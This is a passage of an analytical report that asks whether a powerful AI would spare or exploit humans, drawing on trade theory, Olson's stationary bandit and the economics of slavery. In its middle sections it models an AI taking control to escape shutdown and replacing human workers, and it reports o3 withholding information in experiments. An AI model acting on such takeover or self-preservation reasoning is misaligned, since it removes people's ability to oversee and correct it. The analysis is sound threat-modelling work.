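Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's foreign reserves. Russia reduced its gas deliveries to Germany in the summer of 2022 and stopped them by early September. Germany bought more gas from Norway and elsewhere, and opened its first terminal for liquefied gas that December. Energy became much more expensive, but Germany got through the winter without rationing gas. Russia found new buyers for its oil, mainly India and China. It could not redirect most of its gas, because the pipelines from its main fields led to Europe. In 2023 the state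 gas company, Gazprom, made its first annual loss in more than twenty years.

Historians and political scientists disagree about why Putin invaded Ukraine. Some emphasize his belief that Ukrainians are not a separate nation, and others emphasize his hostility to NATO's expansion or his fear that Ukraine was moving permanently towards the West. Poor intelligence about Ukrainian resistance probably contributed.

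Reason's *Free Trade Still Promotes Peace, Despite Putin's Reckless War*, an opinion piece, defends the liberal theory by pointing out that state-controlled monopolies handled most of Russia's trade in natural resources. Russia therefore had few independent merchants who could restrain the government, and Montesquieu thought commerce needed such merchants to promote peace. This defence is reasonable, but it limits the theory to countries that have them. The piece adds that Putin could have bought Ukraine's metals for much less than the war cost. That would make the war wasteful only if he mainly wanted metals, but he may have wanted control of Ukraine, which he could not have bought.

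### What happens when one side reduces its dependence

Many governments now want to rely less on their rivals. *The Fragmentation Paradox* (Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig, 2025) models how this could affect the terms of peace and the risk of war. In the model, two governments have a dispute that they can settle if one makes a concession. As in Fearon's account of bluffing, each has a reason to understate what it would lose in a war, and if both understate it too much, they fight.

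Let A and B lose *D*ᴬ and *D*ᴮ percent of their consumption in a war. On average, A has to make a concession worth (*D*ᴬ − *D*ᴮ)/2 percent of consumption, or receives one if this number is negative. The probability that they settle is

((*D*ᴬ + *D*ᴮ)/η)²

if the combined loss is below η, and 1 otherwise. Here η measures how much the two sides hide from each other. The difference between their losses therefore determines who pays, while the total determines how likely they are to avoid war. The table gives an invented example in which η is 20.

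| | A's loss in a war | B's loss in a war | A's average concession | Chance of settling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 12% | 8% | 2% | 100% |
| A reduces its dependence | 9% | 8% | 0.5% | 72% |
| B reduces its dependence | 12% | 5% | 3.5% | 72% |

When A reduces its dependence, it keeps more in a settlement but faces a greater risk of war. This is the paradox in the title. When B reduces its dependence, A faces the same extra risk and must also concede more.

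Mayer and colleagues then apply the model to the United States and China. They estimate that a conventional war between them would have reduced American consumption by 14.4 percent in 2014, the year when American losses would have been greatest. Most of this comes from an assumed 13 percent fall in output from war damage, and only about 1.3 percentage points from lost trade. In the mid-1990s China had more to lose than the United States, and the model implies that China was making concessions worth about 0.2 percent of American consumption to keep the peace, though nobody has observed such concessions directly. In the model, they had disappeared by 2015 because the United States had come to rely much more on Chinese goods.

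In a simulation based on trade in 2018, tariffs that raised the cost of bringing Chinese goods to the United States by 25 percent cut these imports by about two-thirds. The chance of settling a dispute without war fell from 100 to about 97 percent. Because the tariffs also reduced China's dependence on American customers, the United States gained almost no bargaining power and did not get the better terms that the theory had seemed to predict.

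The starting figure of 100 percent is an assumption, since there are no data on how much the two governments hide from each other. Under this assumption, the best increase in trade costs for the United States is 8 percent, compared with 13 percent if it ignored the risk of war. If a dispute had only a 60 percent chance of ending peacefully to begin with, the best increase would be about 13 percent, because limiting the damage from a likely war would matter more. The advice to keep trading with a rival is therefore strongest when war already seems unlikely. A nuclear war would do so much damage that the loss of trade would hardly affect the calculation.

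### Trade that shifts power and economic coercion

Trade can also weaken peace by changing which side is stronger. Zeng (2024), in *Microchips and sneakers*, argues that a state may accept a temporary loss of trade for a lasting political or territorial gain. Trade between the United States and China grew more than a hundredfold between 1980 and 2010, yet fears of a military conflict later increased. In Zeng's account, trade calms relations less when the weaker country becomes better at turning its gains from trade into military power, provided the initial gap in power is not extreme. Zeng finds statistical support for this claim.

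What trading partners sell matters as well as how much they sell. Microchips add more to a country's military power than sneakers do. If people used computing power to pay AIs for their work, they would be selling the AIs something closer to microchips than to sneakers.

Governments increasingly use trade to put pressure on one another. Aizenman and colleagues used a database of reported events to measure hostility between countries each month, distinguishing among fighting, sanctions, military threats and ordinary diplomatic quarrels. When they gave more weight to countries that trade more, the share of hostility involving economic pressure nearly doubled over the past decade. They describe this as a shift from military confrontation to economic coercion. Retaliation added to the loss of trade over several months.

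Econbrowser's *Quantifying Trade Destruction from Bombs & Bullets vs. Taxes and Sanctions*, a summary of the study, reports that the conflict between the United States and China has been overwhelmingly economic. By contrast, relations between Russia and Ukraine became militarized long before 2022. The researchers estimate that worsening relations since 2015 have put about $334 billion of trade at risk, or 2.4 percent of world trade in 2015, with the United States and China accounting for half. This figure overstates the damage to the countries involved because it ignores trade they moved to other partners.

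Sanctions usually kill fewer people than wars, so replacing wars with sanctions would be welcome. But governments' growing reliance on economic pressure does not show that they would otherwise have gone to war. Economic pressure can also come before a war if the country under pressure decides it can no longer rely on trade, as Japan did.

### When one side no longer needs the other

Japan tried to end its dependence by conquest, and Germany ended its own by finding other suppliers. An optimizer that relied on human workers could try either, or could build machines to replace them. It could do so without being hostile. Suppose it estimates a 5 percent chance each year that people will stop working for it, which would reduce its output by 10 units. The expected loss is 0.5 units a year. If a permanent gain is again worth 20 times its yearly amount, the optimizer would give up as much as 10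 units to remove this risk for good, even if the machines did the work no better than people.

A more capable optimizer would probably see this danger sooner and find substitutes faster. Japan could not invent a replacement for oil in the time it had, but AI might design robots that take over the remaining human jobs. People would probably help, since companies already have their own reasons to automate work. Human labour could therefore lose its value as leverage without any AI planning it.

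Until then, people could threaten to withhold electricity, computer chips or their own work. The threat might restrain an AI that expected supplies to continue as long as it behaved well. If it expected people to cut it off anyway, it would have the same reason as Japan to seize what it needed while it could. People might reassure it by promising never to cut it off, but they would then give up their leverage.

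Meanwhile, people may come to rely on AI to produce their food and run their hospitals and power grids. Like Bulgaria, or country A in the last row of the table, they would then have more to lose from a break in trade and less to offer in return. They would have to secure any terms they wanted before AI stopped needing their labour, and those terms would last only if people could still enforce them.

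## Whether a dominant power spares those it can exploit

Once people cannot enforce a bargain, they depend on the stronger side's own reasons for keeping it. Premise 4 of the efficiency argument is that an optimizer's restraint would last and would be good enough to count as benevolence. Thompson gives the best recent defence of the idea that restraint could last. He asks how an AI that gives human welfare no weight would treat people it could rob. He considers four settings in which the AI wants zinc that people own and produce, making people weaker in each, and finds something that could hold the AI back in every one.

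### Thompson's four settings

In the mildest setting, the AI chooses whether to buy zinc or steal it, and people can still punish a theft by fining the AI or limiting its electricity. Punishing the AI also hurts them, so they will do it only if letting the theft stand would hurt them more. If they would lose 50 from a theft and 20 from punishing it, the AI expects punishment and buys the zinc. If they would instead lose 80 from punishing it, the AI steals.

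In the second setting no government can punish the AI, but several equally strong AIs each control a territory. If the local AI takes everything, people can move part of their production to a rival's territory, so a patient AI takes less to keep them. Thompson calls this a "market for theft". It restrains the AI only if some rival would take less and the AI wants something people can carry away. Miners who leave can't take the ore with them, and an AI that wanted the land itself might prefer that they go.

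In the third case, a single AI rules everyone and nobody can escape. The AI never pays for zinc, because it can just take it. But if it takes everything, people have little reason to produce more, so it may tax them instead.

In the last setting, the AI has only one opportunity to take anything, perhaps because many AIs have weak claims on the same zinc. Thompson adapts a model that the economist Peter Leeson used to explain trade with bandits in precolonial west central Africa. People produce only enough for themselves, which leaves little worth stealing, so an AI that wants more has to pay before they produce it. Suppose the zinc is worth 25 to the AI after subtracting the payment, and the AI could gain 20 now by ignoring people and doing something else. It will pay in advance if it values later gains at least 80 percent as much as immediate ones.

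This last result depends on the game ending when people deliver the zinc, which gives the AI no chance to take its payment back. The AI in the model also can't force people to work. Thompson is right that an AI can't steal goods that don't exist yet, but it could steal land, power stations and ore, which already exist.

### The stationary bandit

The third setting is most relevant to a superintelligence that nobody can resist. Thompson bases it on *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993), in which the economist Mancur Olson asked why people might prefer a thief who stays to one who leaves. Feng Yu-hsiang, one of the warlords who controlled much of China in the 1920s, taxed his subjects heavily but also suppressed bandits, and most of them seem to have preferred him to the bandits.

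A roving bandit takes everything, since whatever he leaves will go to the next bandit. A stationary bandit who keeps other thieves out can take from the same people every year. He collects more in the long run if his victims keep enough to make work worthwhile, and he has a reason to stop anyone from killing or maiming them. Olson calls this stake in his subjects' output an encompassing interest. A ruler who receives a third of any increase in national income will keep spending on roads or policing as long as each extra dollar raises that income by at least three dollars.

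The same interest leads the ruler to take as much as he can. Suppose people would produce 100 units without taxes, and one unit less for each percentage point of tax. The ruler collects the most at a rate of 50 percent, when they produce 50 and he takes 25. They keep the other 25, a quarter of what they would have had without taxes.

Olson compares a ruler who lives off taxes, whom he calls a stationary bandit, to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle, rather than to a wolf hunting elk. He credits stationary bandits with most of the progress of civilization up to about the French Revolution. But an AI that valued people only for their taxes would have little reason to support those too old or ill to work, unless losing them made their relatives work less.

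### When taxing beats taking everything

In Thompson's model, *S* is what the AI gains in the first year if it takes everything, and *s* is what it can take in each later year from the people it has ruined. *T* is what it collects each year if it taxes people instead. The AI's patience, *d*, is again the weight it gives to gains one year later.

Taxing for ever is worth T/(1 − *d*). Taking everything is worth S + *ds*/(1 − *d*). The AI therefore taxes if

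T/(1 − *d*) ≥ S + *ds*/(1 − *d*).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *d* and rearranging gives

*d*(S − *s*) ≥ S − T.

The left side is the later loss the AI would suffer by taking everything, discounted for its impatience, and the right side is what it gives up this year by taxing instead.

Suppose an AI can either collect a tax of T = 30 every year, or take everything this year, worth S = 100, and get only *s* = 10 in each later year. Let *d* be its patience, the weight it gives next year's income relative to this year's. The AI taxes if *d* is at least (S − T)/(S − *s*) = 70/90, or about 0.78. At a patience of 0.9, taxing is worth 300 and taking everything is worth 190. At 0.7, taxing is worth 100 and taking everything is worth about 123.

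Thompson expects a superintelligence to pass this test easily, because it could keep backup copies of itself and should plan for a very long existence. He warns that some proposals to make AIs safer by giving them short-term goals could backfire, since a powerful but short-sighted AI would have more reason to take everything at once.

However, patience restrains an AI only if it also expects to remain in control. Suppose an AI has a patience of 0.99 but sees a 25 percent chance each year that a rival will take over its territory and leave it with nothing. Next year's gains are worth only 0.99 × 0.75 ≈ 0.74 of this year's, so it takes everything now. Olson observed the same in human rulers, who confiscate property and repudiate debts when they expect a short reign. Subjects cry "long live the king," he argued, because they are safer under a king who expects to last. A succession of AIs, each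 likely to lose its position to a better one, might be worse for people than a single AI whose position is secure.

Thompson also suggests that a patient AI might limit its own power, for instance by promising a maximum tax rate, so that people invest more. Rulers have sometimes done this. But Olson points out that nobody can fully trust an absolute ruler's promises, because no court can overrule him. Olson could not find any long, unbroken line of absolute rulers who consistently respected their subjects' property and contracts. If people doubted the AI's promise, they would invest less than it hoped.

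### When the optimizer can replace people

In the model, taking everything ruins the economy because nobody else can do the work. Suppose instead that the AI can replace people with machines and earn 40 a year from the land, mines and energy those people had used. Taking everything is now worth 100 + 40*d*/(1 − *d*), which is more than 30/(1 − *d*) at every level of patience because the AI gains more this year and every year after.

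Being able to replace people with machines makes taxing them less attractive even before the machines earn more than people pay. If machines would earn 25 a year, the AI needs a patience of at least 70/75, or about 0.93, to keep taxing. At 29 a year it needs 0.986, and at 30 or more no level of patience is enough.

But suppose building the machines takes 150 units of resources at the start. The table shows what each choice is then worth to the AI, with the highest value for each level of patience in bold.

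| Patience | Tax people | Take everything, without replacing people | Take everything and replace people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 100 | **123** | 43 |
| 0.80 | **150** | 140 | 110 |
| 0.90 | 300 | 190 | **310** |
| 0.99 | 3,000 | 1,090 | **3,910** |

An AI taxes people only if its patience is between about 0.78 and 0.89. Below that range it plunders them, and above it the AI replaces them. The range narrows as machines become cheaper to build, and it disappears once they cost less than 105. If a superintelligence would be patient, as Thompson argues, that makes it more likely to replace people. Patience also favored seizure when the optimizer was choosing between seizure and trade.

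Thompson uses comparative advantage to argue that people would remain worth taxing, since the AI could use its computing power for something more valuable than producing zinc. The argument has the same weakness here as when people were selling their work, because the AI might gain more from the land and energy people use than from taxing them. The AI also doesn't have to spend that computing power on zinc if a simple machine can produce it.

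Olson notes that hunter-gatherers had little reason to conquer another tribe or keep slaves, because captives could not produce enough beyond their own needs to justify guarding them. An AI might likewise gain too little from people's labor to justify controlling them. It could then leave them alone, but only if they held nothing it wanted for another purpose.

Thompson briefly considers an AI that is self-sufficient and does not want anything people own, but harms them as a side effect, for example through pollution. He suggests that people could pay it to stop, drawing on the economist Ronald Coase's argument that the parties to such a dispute can bargain to an efficient result if deals are easy enough to make and enforce. But people would struggle to pay an AI that wanted nothing they had, and an AI that did want something could take it.

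None of this refutes Thompson's stated conclusion that catastrophe is not inevitable. His model describes well how an AI might behave while it still needed human work. He also says that the worst outcome can occur only if people can neither punish the AI nor leave, and the AI is short-sighted. But a far-sighted AI with a cheap substitute for human work could produce an equally bad outcome.

### Why patience can favour confrontation

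*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion to Thompson's about patience. In its model, a misaligned AI earns a reward of 1 in each period it operates, but there is a fixed chance *p* each period that people will permanently shut it down. The AI can remove this danger by taking control, but it then loses *C* once and forgoes the first period's reward.

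The AI's expected reward is 1/(1 − *d*(1 − *p*)) if it cooperates and *d*/(1 − *d*) − C if it takes control at once, where *d* is its patience, *p* is the risk of shutdown and C is the loss from taking control. With *d* at 0.99 and *p* at 1 percent, cooperation is worth about 50.25 and control is worth 99 − C. Taking control is therefore better for the AI if C is below about 48.75, or almost 49 periods' reward.

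A less patient AI will give up much less reward to protect its future. With a patience of 0.9 and a 10 percent risk of shutdown, it would give up at most about 3.7 periods' reward. With a patience of 0.5, it would not take control even if it faced a 50 percent risk of shutdown in every period and taking control meant losing only the first period's reward.

Patience has different effects in the two models because the losses come at different times. In Thompson's model, the AI gains immediately by taking everything and suffers the losses later, whereas in Saklakov's the losses come before the gains, as when the AI builds machines to replace people.

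Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds. Suppose instead that it succeeds with probability *q*, and that people shut the AI down if it fails. With the same patience of 0.99 and 1 percent risk of shutdown, an attempt is worth 99*q* − C. Even if the cost C is zero, an attempt is worthwhile for the AI only if the chance of success is above about 51 percent. At 60 percent, the AI would accept a cost of at most about 9 periods' reward, and at 90 percent, about 39. An AI that expected its chances to improve might also wait, which Saklakov notes but leaves out of the analysis.

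Saklakov also assumes that the AI's reward stays the same after it takes control, even though people stop cooperating. If its reward fell by half without their help, control would be worth at most 49.5, and the AI would do better to cooperate. His model thus assumes that the AI can replace people, which Thompson's model rules out. Whether the AI does better to cooperate depends at least as much on how important human work is to it as on how patient it is.

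Thompson's AI can also avoid punishment by behaving well, while Saklakov's faces the same risk of shutdown however it behaves. If people could credibly promise never to shut down a cooperative AI, cooperation would be worth 100 in the example, and taking control would never be worth more than 99. But people making that promise would need to be able to tell a cooperative AI from one that was waiting for a better opportunity.

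Saklakov argues that if the AI would lose nothing by taking control and people know this, they will try to shut it down first, so no stable peace is possible. Peace can last if the AI would lose by fighting. Saklakov represents an aligned AI as one for which harming people is an enormous loss. This makes the AI safe by assumption, because Saklakov doesn't model how it came to care.

### Whether conquest has paid

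Thompson's dominant AI resembles an army occupying a defeated country. In *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996), the political scientist Peter Liberman challenged the view, which Angell had helped to popularize, that a conqueror cannot profit from a modern economy. He studied five cases:

- Germany's occupation of Belgium and Luxembourg in the First World War
- the Franco-Belgian occupation of the Ruhr and Rhineland in 1923–24
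- Japan's empire from 1910 to 1945
- Germany's occupation of Western Europe from 1940 to 1944
- the Soviet empire in Eastern Europe from 1945 to 1989.

Liberman concluded that ruthless conquerors could profit by repressing resistance and forcing people to collaborate. Rich, modern societies gave them more to take and more ways to control people. Conquest brought no significant gains in Belgium or in the first phase of the Ruhr occupation, which he blamed on a lack of ruthlessness. He wrote that a conqueror can mobilize a modern society intensively for a short time or control and "farm" it, in a passage quoted in *Vassals can be good for you*, a Times Higher Education review of his book.

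In *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest* (1999), the political scientist Stephen Brooks raises two main objections. The first is that Liberman studied only countries that conquerors had occupied well enough to start exploiting, which may have been the countries least likely to resist. The Nazis drew large gains from France, but they might have found Britain much harder to exploit if they had invaded it.

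The other objection concerns the Soviet empire, the only case after 1945. Brooks cites an estimate that the empire cost the Soviet Union up to 3 percent of its national product in 1980, with nearly two-thirds of this going to Eastern Europe. In 1988 a report to the Soviet premier put the subsidy to the East European allies at $17 billion a year. Liberman replied that these countries' spending on their own armies was worth more to Moscow than the subsidies, but Brooks doubts that the armies were loyal or effective enough to be worth that much.

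Brooks also argues that conquering the most advanced economies now brings smaller gains, because firms spread production across several countries and depend more on knowledge. A conqueror gains less from a factory if its parts come from abroad and its engineers have fled. This is a good reason for human conquerors to hesitate, but it would be a weaker one for a superintelligence that already knew more than the engineers and could make the parts itself.

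Liberman leaves out what the conqueror spent on winning the war and what it lost when other countries retaliated. Even Liberman accepts that conquest is usually unprofitable once these costs are included. They would be small for an AI that had no rivals and could win easily, so his narrower question, which excludes them, is more relevant. His answer partly supports Thompson, since conquerors did find people more useful at work than dead, but they got that work through repression.

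Germany treated people very differently where it wanted land and food more than their labour. In 1941 its planners expected tens of millions of people in the Soviet Union to starve as Germany diverted grain to its army and population. About 2 million Soviet prisoners of war had died in German captivity by early 1942, most from hunger, disease and exposure. Conditions improved somewhat for many of the survivors as Germany ran short of workers and began to use them as forced labour. Racial ideology was a major cause of these deaths, so they do not show what a purely calculating power would have done. But the change in policy fits the idea that an exploiter's restraint depends on how much it needs its victims' work.

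### When replacing workers was cheaper

Thompson argues that even an AI that enslaved people would give them healthcare and education if that let it extract more from them over time, and that its self-interest would protect them from gratuitous cruelty. Sugar planters in the British Caribbean had a similar stake in the people they enslaved, whom they owned outright and could pass on to their heirs.

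Slave ships brought about 2 million people to the British Caribbean in the eighteenth century, according to *Plantation Slavery in the British Caribbean* (Burnard, 2023). About 120,000 of them went on to Spanish America or British North America. But in 1800 the region's enslaved population was only 591,000, because deaths greatly outnumbered births.

Some planters apparently calculated that working enslaved people to exhaustion and buying others to replace them was cheaper than giving them moderate work and plenty of food. John Newton, a former slave-ship captain who became a clergyman and campaigned against the trade, was told that planters had found this "much the cheaper", and that on several estates in Antigua an enslaved person seldom survived for more than nine years. Spartacus Educational's *John Newton* quotes his account. Discovering Bristol's *The plantation economy* dates the conversation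 to 1751 and says that planters generally found this cheaper before the 1760s. Newton was repeating what one man had told him, so nine years may not have been typical.

Suppose that, after the cost of their keep, a person worked to exhaustion earns their owner 12 a year for nine years, while someone given moderate work and enough food earns 8 a year for 25 years. If a replacement costs 40, the owner makes about 7.6 a year by working people to death and 6.4 by keeping them alive. If a replacement costs 80, he makes about 3.1 a year by working them to death and 4.8 by keeping them alive. An owner who planned to keep the estate for ever would make the same comparison, so planning for the long term would not protect the workers while replacements were cheap.

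Planters' treatment of enslaved people depended on how much more they could produce by driving them harder, as well as on the price of replacements. Although the price of enslaved people rose sharply in the second half of the century, which should have encouraged planters to keep them alive, Burnard reports that the yearly excess of deaths over births rose between the second and third quarters of the century, from 2.5 to 3.4 percent in Jamaica and from 2.8 to 4.8 percent in Barbados. Sugar prices were falling, and planters drove people harder to make up for it. Output per worker doubled between 1750 and 1810. In the example, if harder driving raised yearly output from 12 to 16, working people to death would be profitable until a replacement cost about 112.

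Britain ended its slave trade in 1807, and planters could no longer buy people from Africa. The historian Barry Higman reports that the enslaved population of the British Caribbean fell from 775,000 that year to 665,000 in 1834, or about 0.6 percent a year. Deaths had exceeded births by a much wider margin before the trade ended. Planters now had more reason to keep people alive, but the improvement may owe as much to the end of new arrivals, many of whom had died within a few years of landing. In most of the main sugar colonies, the population kept shrinking even though owners could not replace those who died.

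In North America, by contrast, slave traders landed only about 427,000 Africans, but by 1865 the black population of the United States was more than ten times as large. Most planters there grew cotton, tobacco or rice, which were less deadly to produce than sugar. In the sugar districts of Louisiana, deaths exceeded births, although planters bought most of their workers from other American states rather than from Africa. An owner's interest could therefore be consistent with a growing enslaved population, but this depended heavily on the crop.

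The North American figures support Thompson's claim that exploiters may keep their victims alive, but population growth is a poor measure of how well people lived. Slaveholders in the United States whipped people, sold children away from their parents and profited when enslaved women had more children. They had an interest in a large and productive enslaved population, but they could pursue it while making individual lives miserable.

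### Whether exploitation could count as benevolence

Taxation could leave people fairly comfortable. In the earlier example they kept a quarter of what they would have produced without taxes, and in a rich enough economy that could pay for good food, housing and medicine. This outcome might meet Barnett's standard for an acceptable future if people could also live much as they liked. But the ruler leaves them a quarter because a higher tax would bring in less, so it would take more if it found a way to make them work just as hard for less.

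Under slavery, an owner can use force instead of letting people keep part of what they produce. Caribbean overseers whipped people frequently, and after a revolt in Jamaica in 1760 the authorities burned a captured rebel alive. Much of this violence was meant to make people work and to deter resistance, so self-interest gives an owner a reason to be cruel, even if it may protect people from cruelty that serves no purpose.

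Thompson ends with Adam Smith's remark that we do not expect our dinner from the benevolence of the butcher, the brewer or the baker, but from their regard for their own interest. Smith's customer, however, owns his money and can spend it at another shop. Thompson's monopolist never pays for anything, because it always gets more by taxing people than by trading with them.

An AI that taxes people because they are worth more to it alive shows restraint, not benevolence, as this report defines those terms, however well the people live. A benevolent AI would value their lives enough to spare them even if they could pay only 30 a year in tax and machines could earn 40 from their land.

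## Whether more capable AI models cooperate more

Thompson and Saklakov reason about AIs that do not exist yet, but researchers can already test part of the efficiency argument on language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. If better reasoning makes agents avoid wasteful conflict, models that reason better should more often reach outcomes that everyone involved prefers. Researchers have tested this by having models share money, manage simulated fisheries and lead countries through simulated nuclear crises.

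Cooperation in such games can be a sign of restraint or of benevolence. A player who cooperates so that others will keep cooperating is protecting its own future earnings, as the efficiency argument predicts. In the last round, or in a game with only one round, a player who cooperates gives up earnings without getting anything in return.

### Public goods games

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. In their public goods game, four players each start with 100 points and either keep them or put them into a common fund. The experimenters double the fund and divide it equally among all four. A player who contributes therefore gets 50 points back and gives each of the others 50. Everyone ends with 200 points if all contribute and with 100 if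 nobody does. Each model played 100 times.

| Developer | Ordinary model | Contributed | Reasoning model | Contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 96% | o1 | 20% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 2% |
| DeepSeek | V3 | 23% | R1 | 0% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99% | The same model with extended thinking | 93% |

Li and Shirado also produced the effect within a single model. When they made GPT-4o write out 15 steps of reasoning first, its contribution rate fell from 96 to 33 percent.

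A contributor in this one-round game always loses 50 points, so the experiment tests benevolence. The reasoning models mostly kept their points, which was efficient for each model but left the group with fewer points overall. But they were not purely selfish. When Li and Shirado gave each model 100 points and asked how many it would give to a partner who had none, the reasoning models gave 28 to 42 on average, and the ordinary models gave 41 to 50.

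A repeated version of the game tests efficiency, because a player who contributes nothing may lose the others' contributions later. Groups of four played ten rounds without knowing how many there would be. All-GPT-4o groups earned 3,932 points on average, and all-o1 groups earned 740. These figures seem to be the group's combined gain from cooperating, out of a possible 4,000. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding, but GPT-4o then contributed less, and groups with more copies of o1 earned less overall.

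Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, let players enforce cooperation. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds, and each copy received 20 tokens per round. Every round, they could join a group whose members could spend tokens to reward or fine one another. Each player would earn 52 tokens a round if everyone contributed everything, and 40 if nobody contributed. All four ordinary models contributed more than any of the reasoning models. Llama 3.3 70B, an ordinary model, contributed 18.7 tokens on average, about as much as people had in an earlier experiment, while the reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4.

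The results for o3-mini, a reasoning model, complicate this pattern. It contributed more when the experimenters set it to think harder, 12.6 tokens at the high setting compared with 9.3 at the low one. But its earnings fell from 43.7 to 37.0, less than it would have earned if nobody had contributed. Fines probably explain part of the drop, since each one took three tokens from the target and one from the player who imposed it. Judged by its own earnings, the model did not avoid waste, although Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran the high setting only once.

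### Help that costs the helper nothing

Christiano's hope that an AI would spare people rests on how little it would have to give up. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, tested a case in which the helper gives up nothing. Ten copies of a model had to complete tasks using information that other copies held. They kept any information they sent, and all were instructed to maximize the group's revenue. A simple program completed about 204 tasks in 20 rounds by always asking for what it needed and always sharing. Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 79 percent of that, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 65 percent, o3-mini 50 percent and the more capable o3 only 17 percent. Across eight models, general capability did not predict the result.

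Yadav and colleagues automated half of the exchange to find out why o3 did so badly. o3 reached 95 percent of the maximum when software answered every request, but 15 percent when software made the requests and o3 decided whether to answer them. It could do the work, but it withheld information, and in its private notes it described one item as "a great bargaining chip". o3's output nearly tripled when the experimenters paid senders a bonus worth a tenth of a task.

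This tests benevolence because a sender's own score stayed the same whether it helped or not. An indifferent agent would have no reason to help, but a small payment would be enough to make it do so, which is roughly how o3 behaved. The automated test may exaggerate how much models withhold, however. In normal play o3-mini answered about 95 percent of requests, yet it completed only 17 percent of the possible tasks when software made the requests. The large number of automatic requests may have changed how it played.

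### Shared resources and a dominant player

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, built a simulation called GovSim, in which several copies of an AI model share a resource, such as a lake they fish from. The lake holds up to 100 units, whatever the players leave doubles before the next round, and the stock collapses if it falls below 5 (*Theory of Scene*, 2026). If the players together take half the stock each round, they can fish indefinitely. A player who empties the lake loses its own future catches, so GovSim mainly tests efficiency.

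More capable models did better in this game. In 2024, only the largest models ever sustained the resource for all 12 rounds, and even the best did so in fewer than 54 percent of runs. Communication between the players was key to their success.

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) uses a similar game to study unequal power. Four players share a pool of $120, and what they leave doubles each round, up to the same limit. Each round, a player earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what remains. In one version, a "king" moves after three "peasants" and can take everything they leave.

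Like Olson's stationary bandit, a king who only wants a high payoff has good reason to hold back. If all four players take $15, they leave $60, which doubles back to $120. The king earns 20 that round and 240 over 12 rounds. If the king instead takes all $75 that the other three leave in the first round, it earns 25 and the game ends.

Four copies of GPT-5 playing as equals kept the pool going in every run. When one of them was king, the pool always collapsed, after 3.8 rounds on average, and the group's total payoff fell from 925 to 185. Even if the king had received all 185, it would have had less than the 231 that each player averaged among equals. The models seemed to understand the rules. When Borah asked six of them whether an immediate grab or sustainable use would yield more, they chose correctly at least 92 percent of the time.

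GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Flash, however, kept the pool going in every run with a king, and o3 did so in two of five. Borah ran each version only five times. The king also may not have caused all of the damage. GPT-5's kings took an average of about 37 percent of what the peasants left, and GPT-5 took the same share without ruining the pool when Borah limited the dominant player to $30 a round. The peasants may therefore have taken too much as well, or the king may have ruined the pool with a few very large withdrawals.

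### Newer models and the last round

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, including a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each player earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns nothing.

The models were about equally good at games of competition and coordination, but their rates of cooperation ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. The company that developed a model was a better predictor of its cooperation than its size, reasoning ability or generation. The cooperation rate of Google's Flash models rose from 8 percent in version 2.0 to 57 percent in version 3, while that of OpenAI's Mini models fell from 50 percent in GPT-4o to 6 percent in GPT-5.

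Larger models often cooperated more than smaller ones from the same developer, which is the best evidence that cooperation can grow with capability. Anthropic's larger models cooperated about 70 percent of the time and its small ones about 40 percent, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 cooperated 48 percent of the time. But cooperation moved in opposite directions at Google and OpenAI as both companies' models became more capable, which suggests that it depends on how developers train their models.

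In the last round, defecting earns a higher score whatever the other player does, and nobody can punish it afterwards. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time in each of the first nine rounds and never in the tenth. This is self-interested restraint, like the farmer's towards the dairy cow. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 57 percent of last rounds, although this lowered its score, so its behaviour looks more like benevolence. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) similarly reports that Claude 4.6 kept cooperating with generous partners to the end, while GPT-5.2 reliably defected and Gemini 3's choice depended on the circumstances.

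Claude's apparent benevolence was conditional, because it cooperated only 4.5 percent of the time after its partner defected. Affonso notes that Claude may not have been inclined to work out that defecting would benefit it in the last round. The largest models played against fixed programs, and only once for each combination of game and opponent, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

### Simulated wars

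In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) gave two copies of a model a choice between attacking and doing nothing. The game ended as soon as either attacked. A player did best by attacking a peaceful opponent, second best if neither attacked, third best if both attacked, and worst if only the opponent attacked. When the models did not know how long the game would last, 65 percent of games ended in war, nearly always in the first period. The share rose to 81 percent with three players and fell to 42.5 percent with two players who could exchange public messages.

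When Chupilkin told the models that there would be exactly ten periods, all 80 games ended in war. Several models explained that the tenth period has no future peace to protect, so each side should attack. If both will attack in the tenth period, neither has a reason to hold back in the ninth, and the same reasoning leads back to the first. Each step follows from the one before, even though both players would have preferred peace. This is direct evidence against the idea that better reasoning is enough to avoid a wasteful conflict.

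More capable models were not more peaceful either. Across all versions of the game, GPT-5 fought in 96 percent of its games, the smaller GPT-5 Mini in 75 percent, and Anthropic's Sonnet in only 32.5 percent. Sonnet never attacked in the basic two-player game, but it always went to war if it knew when the game would end. Its behavior looks like restraint, whereas Affonso's last-round results for Claude models look like benevolence.

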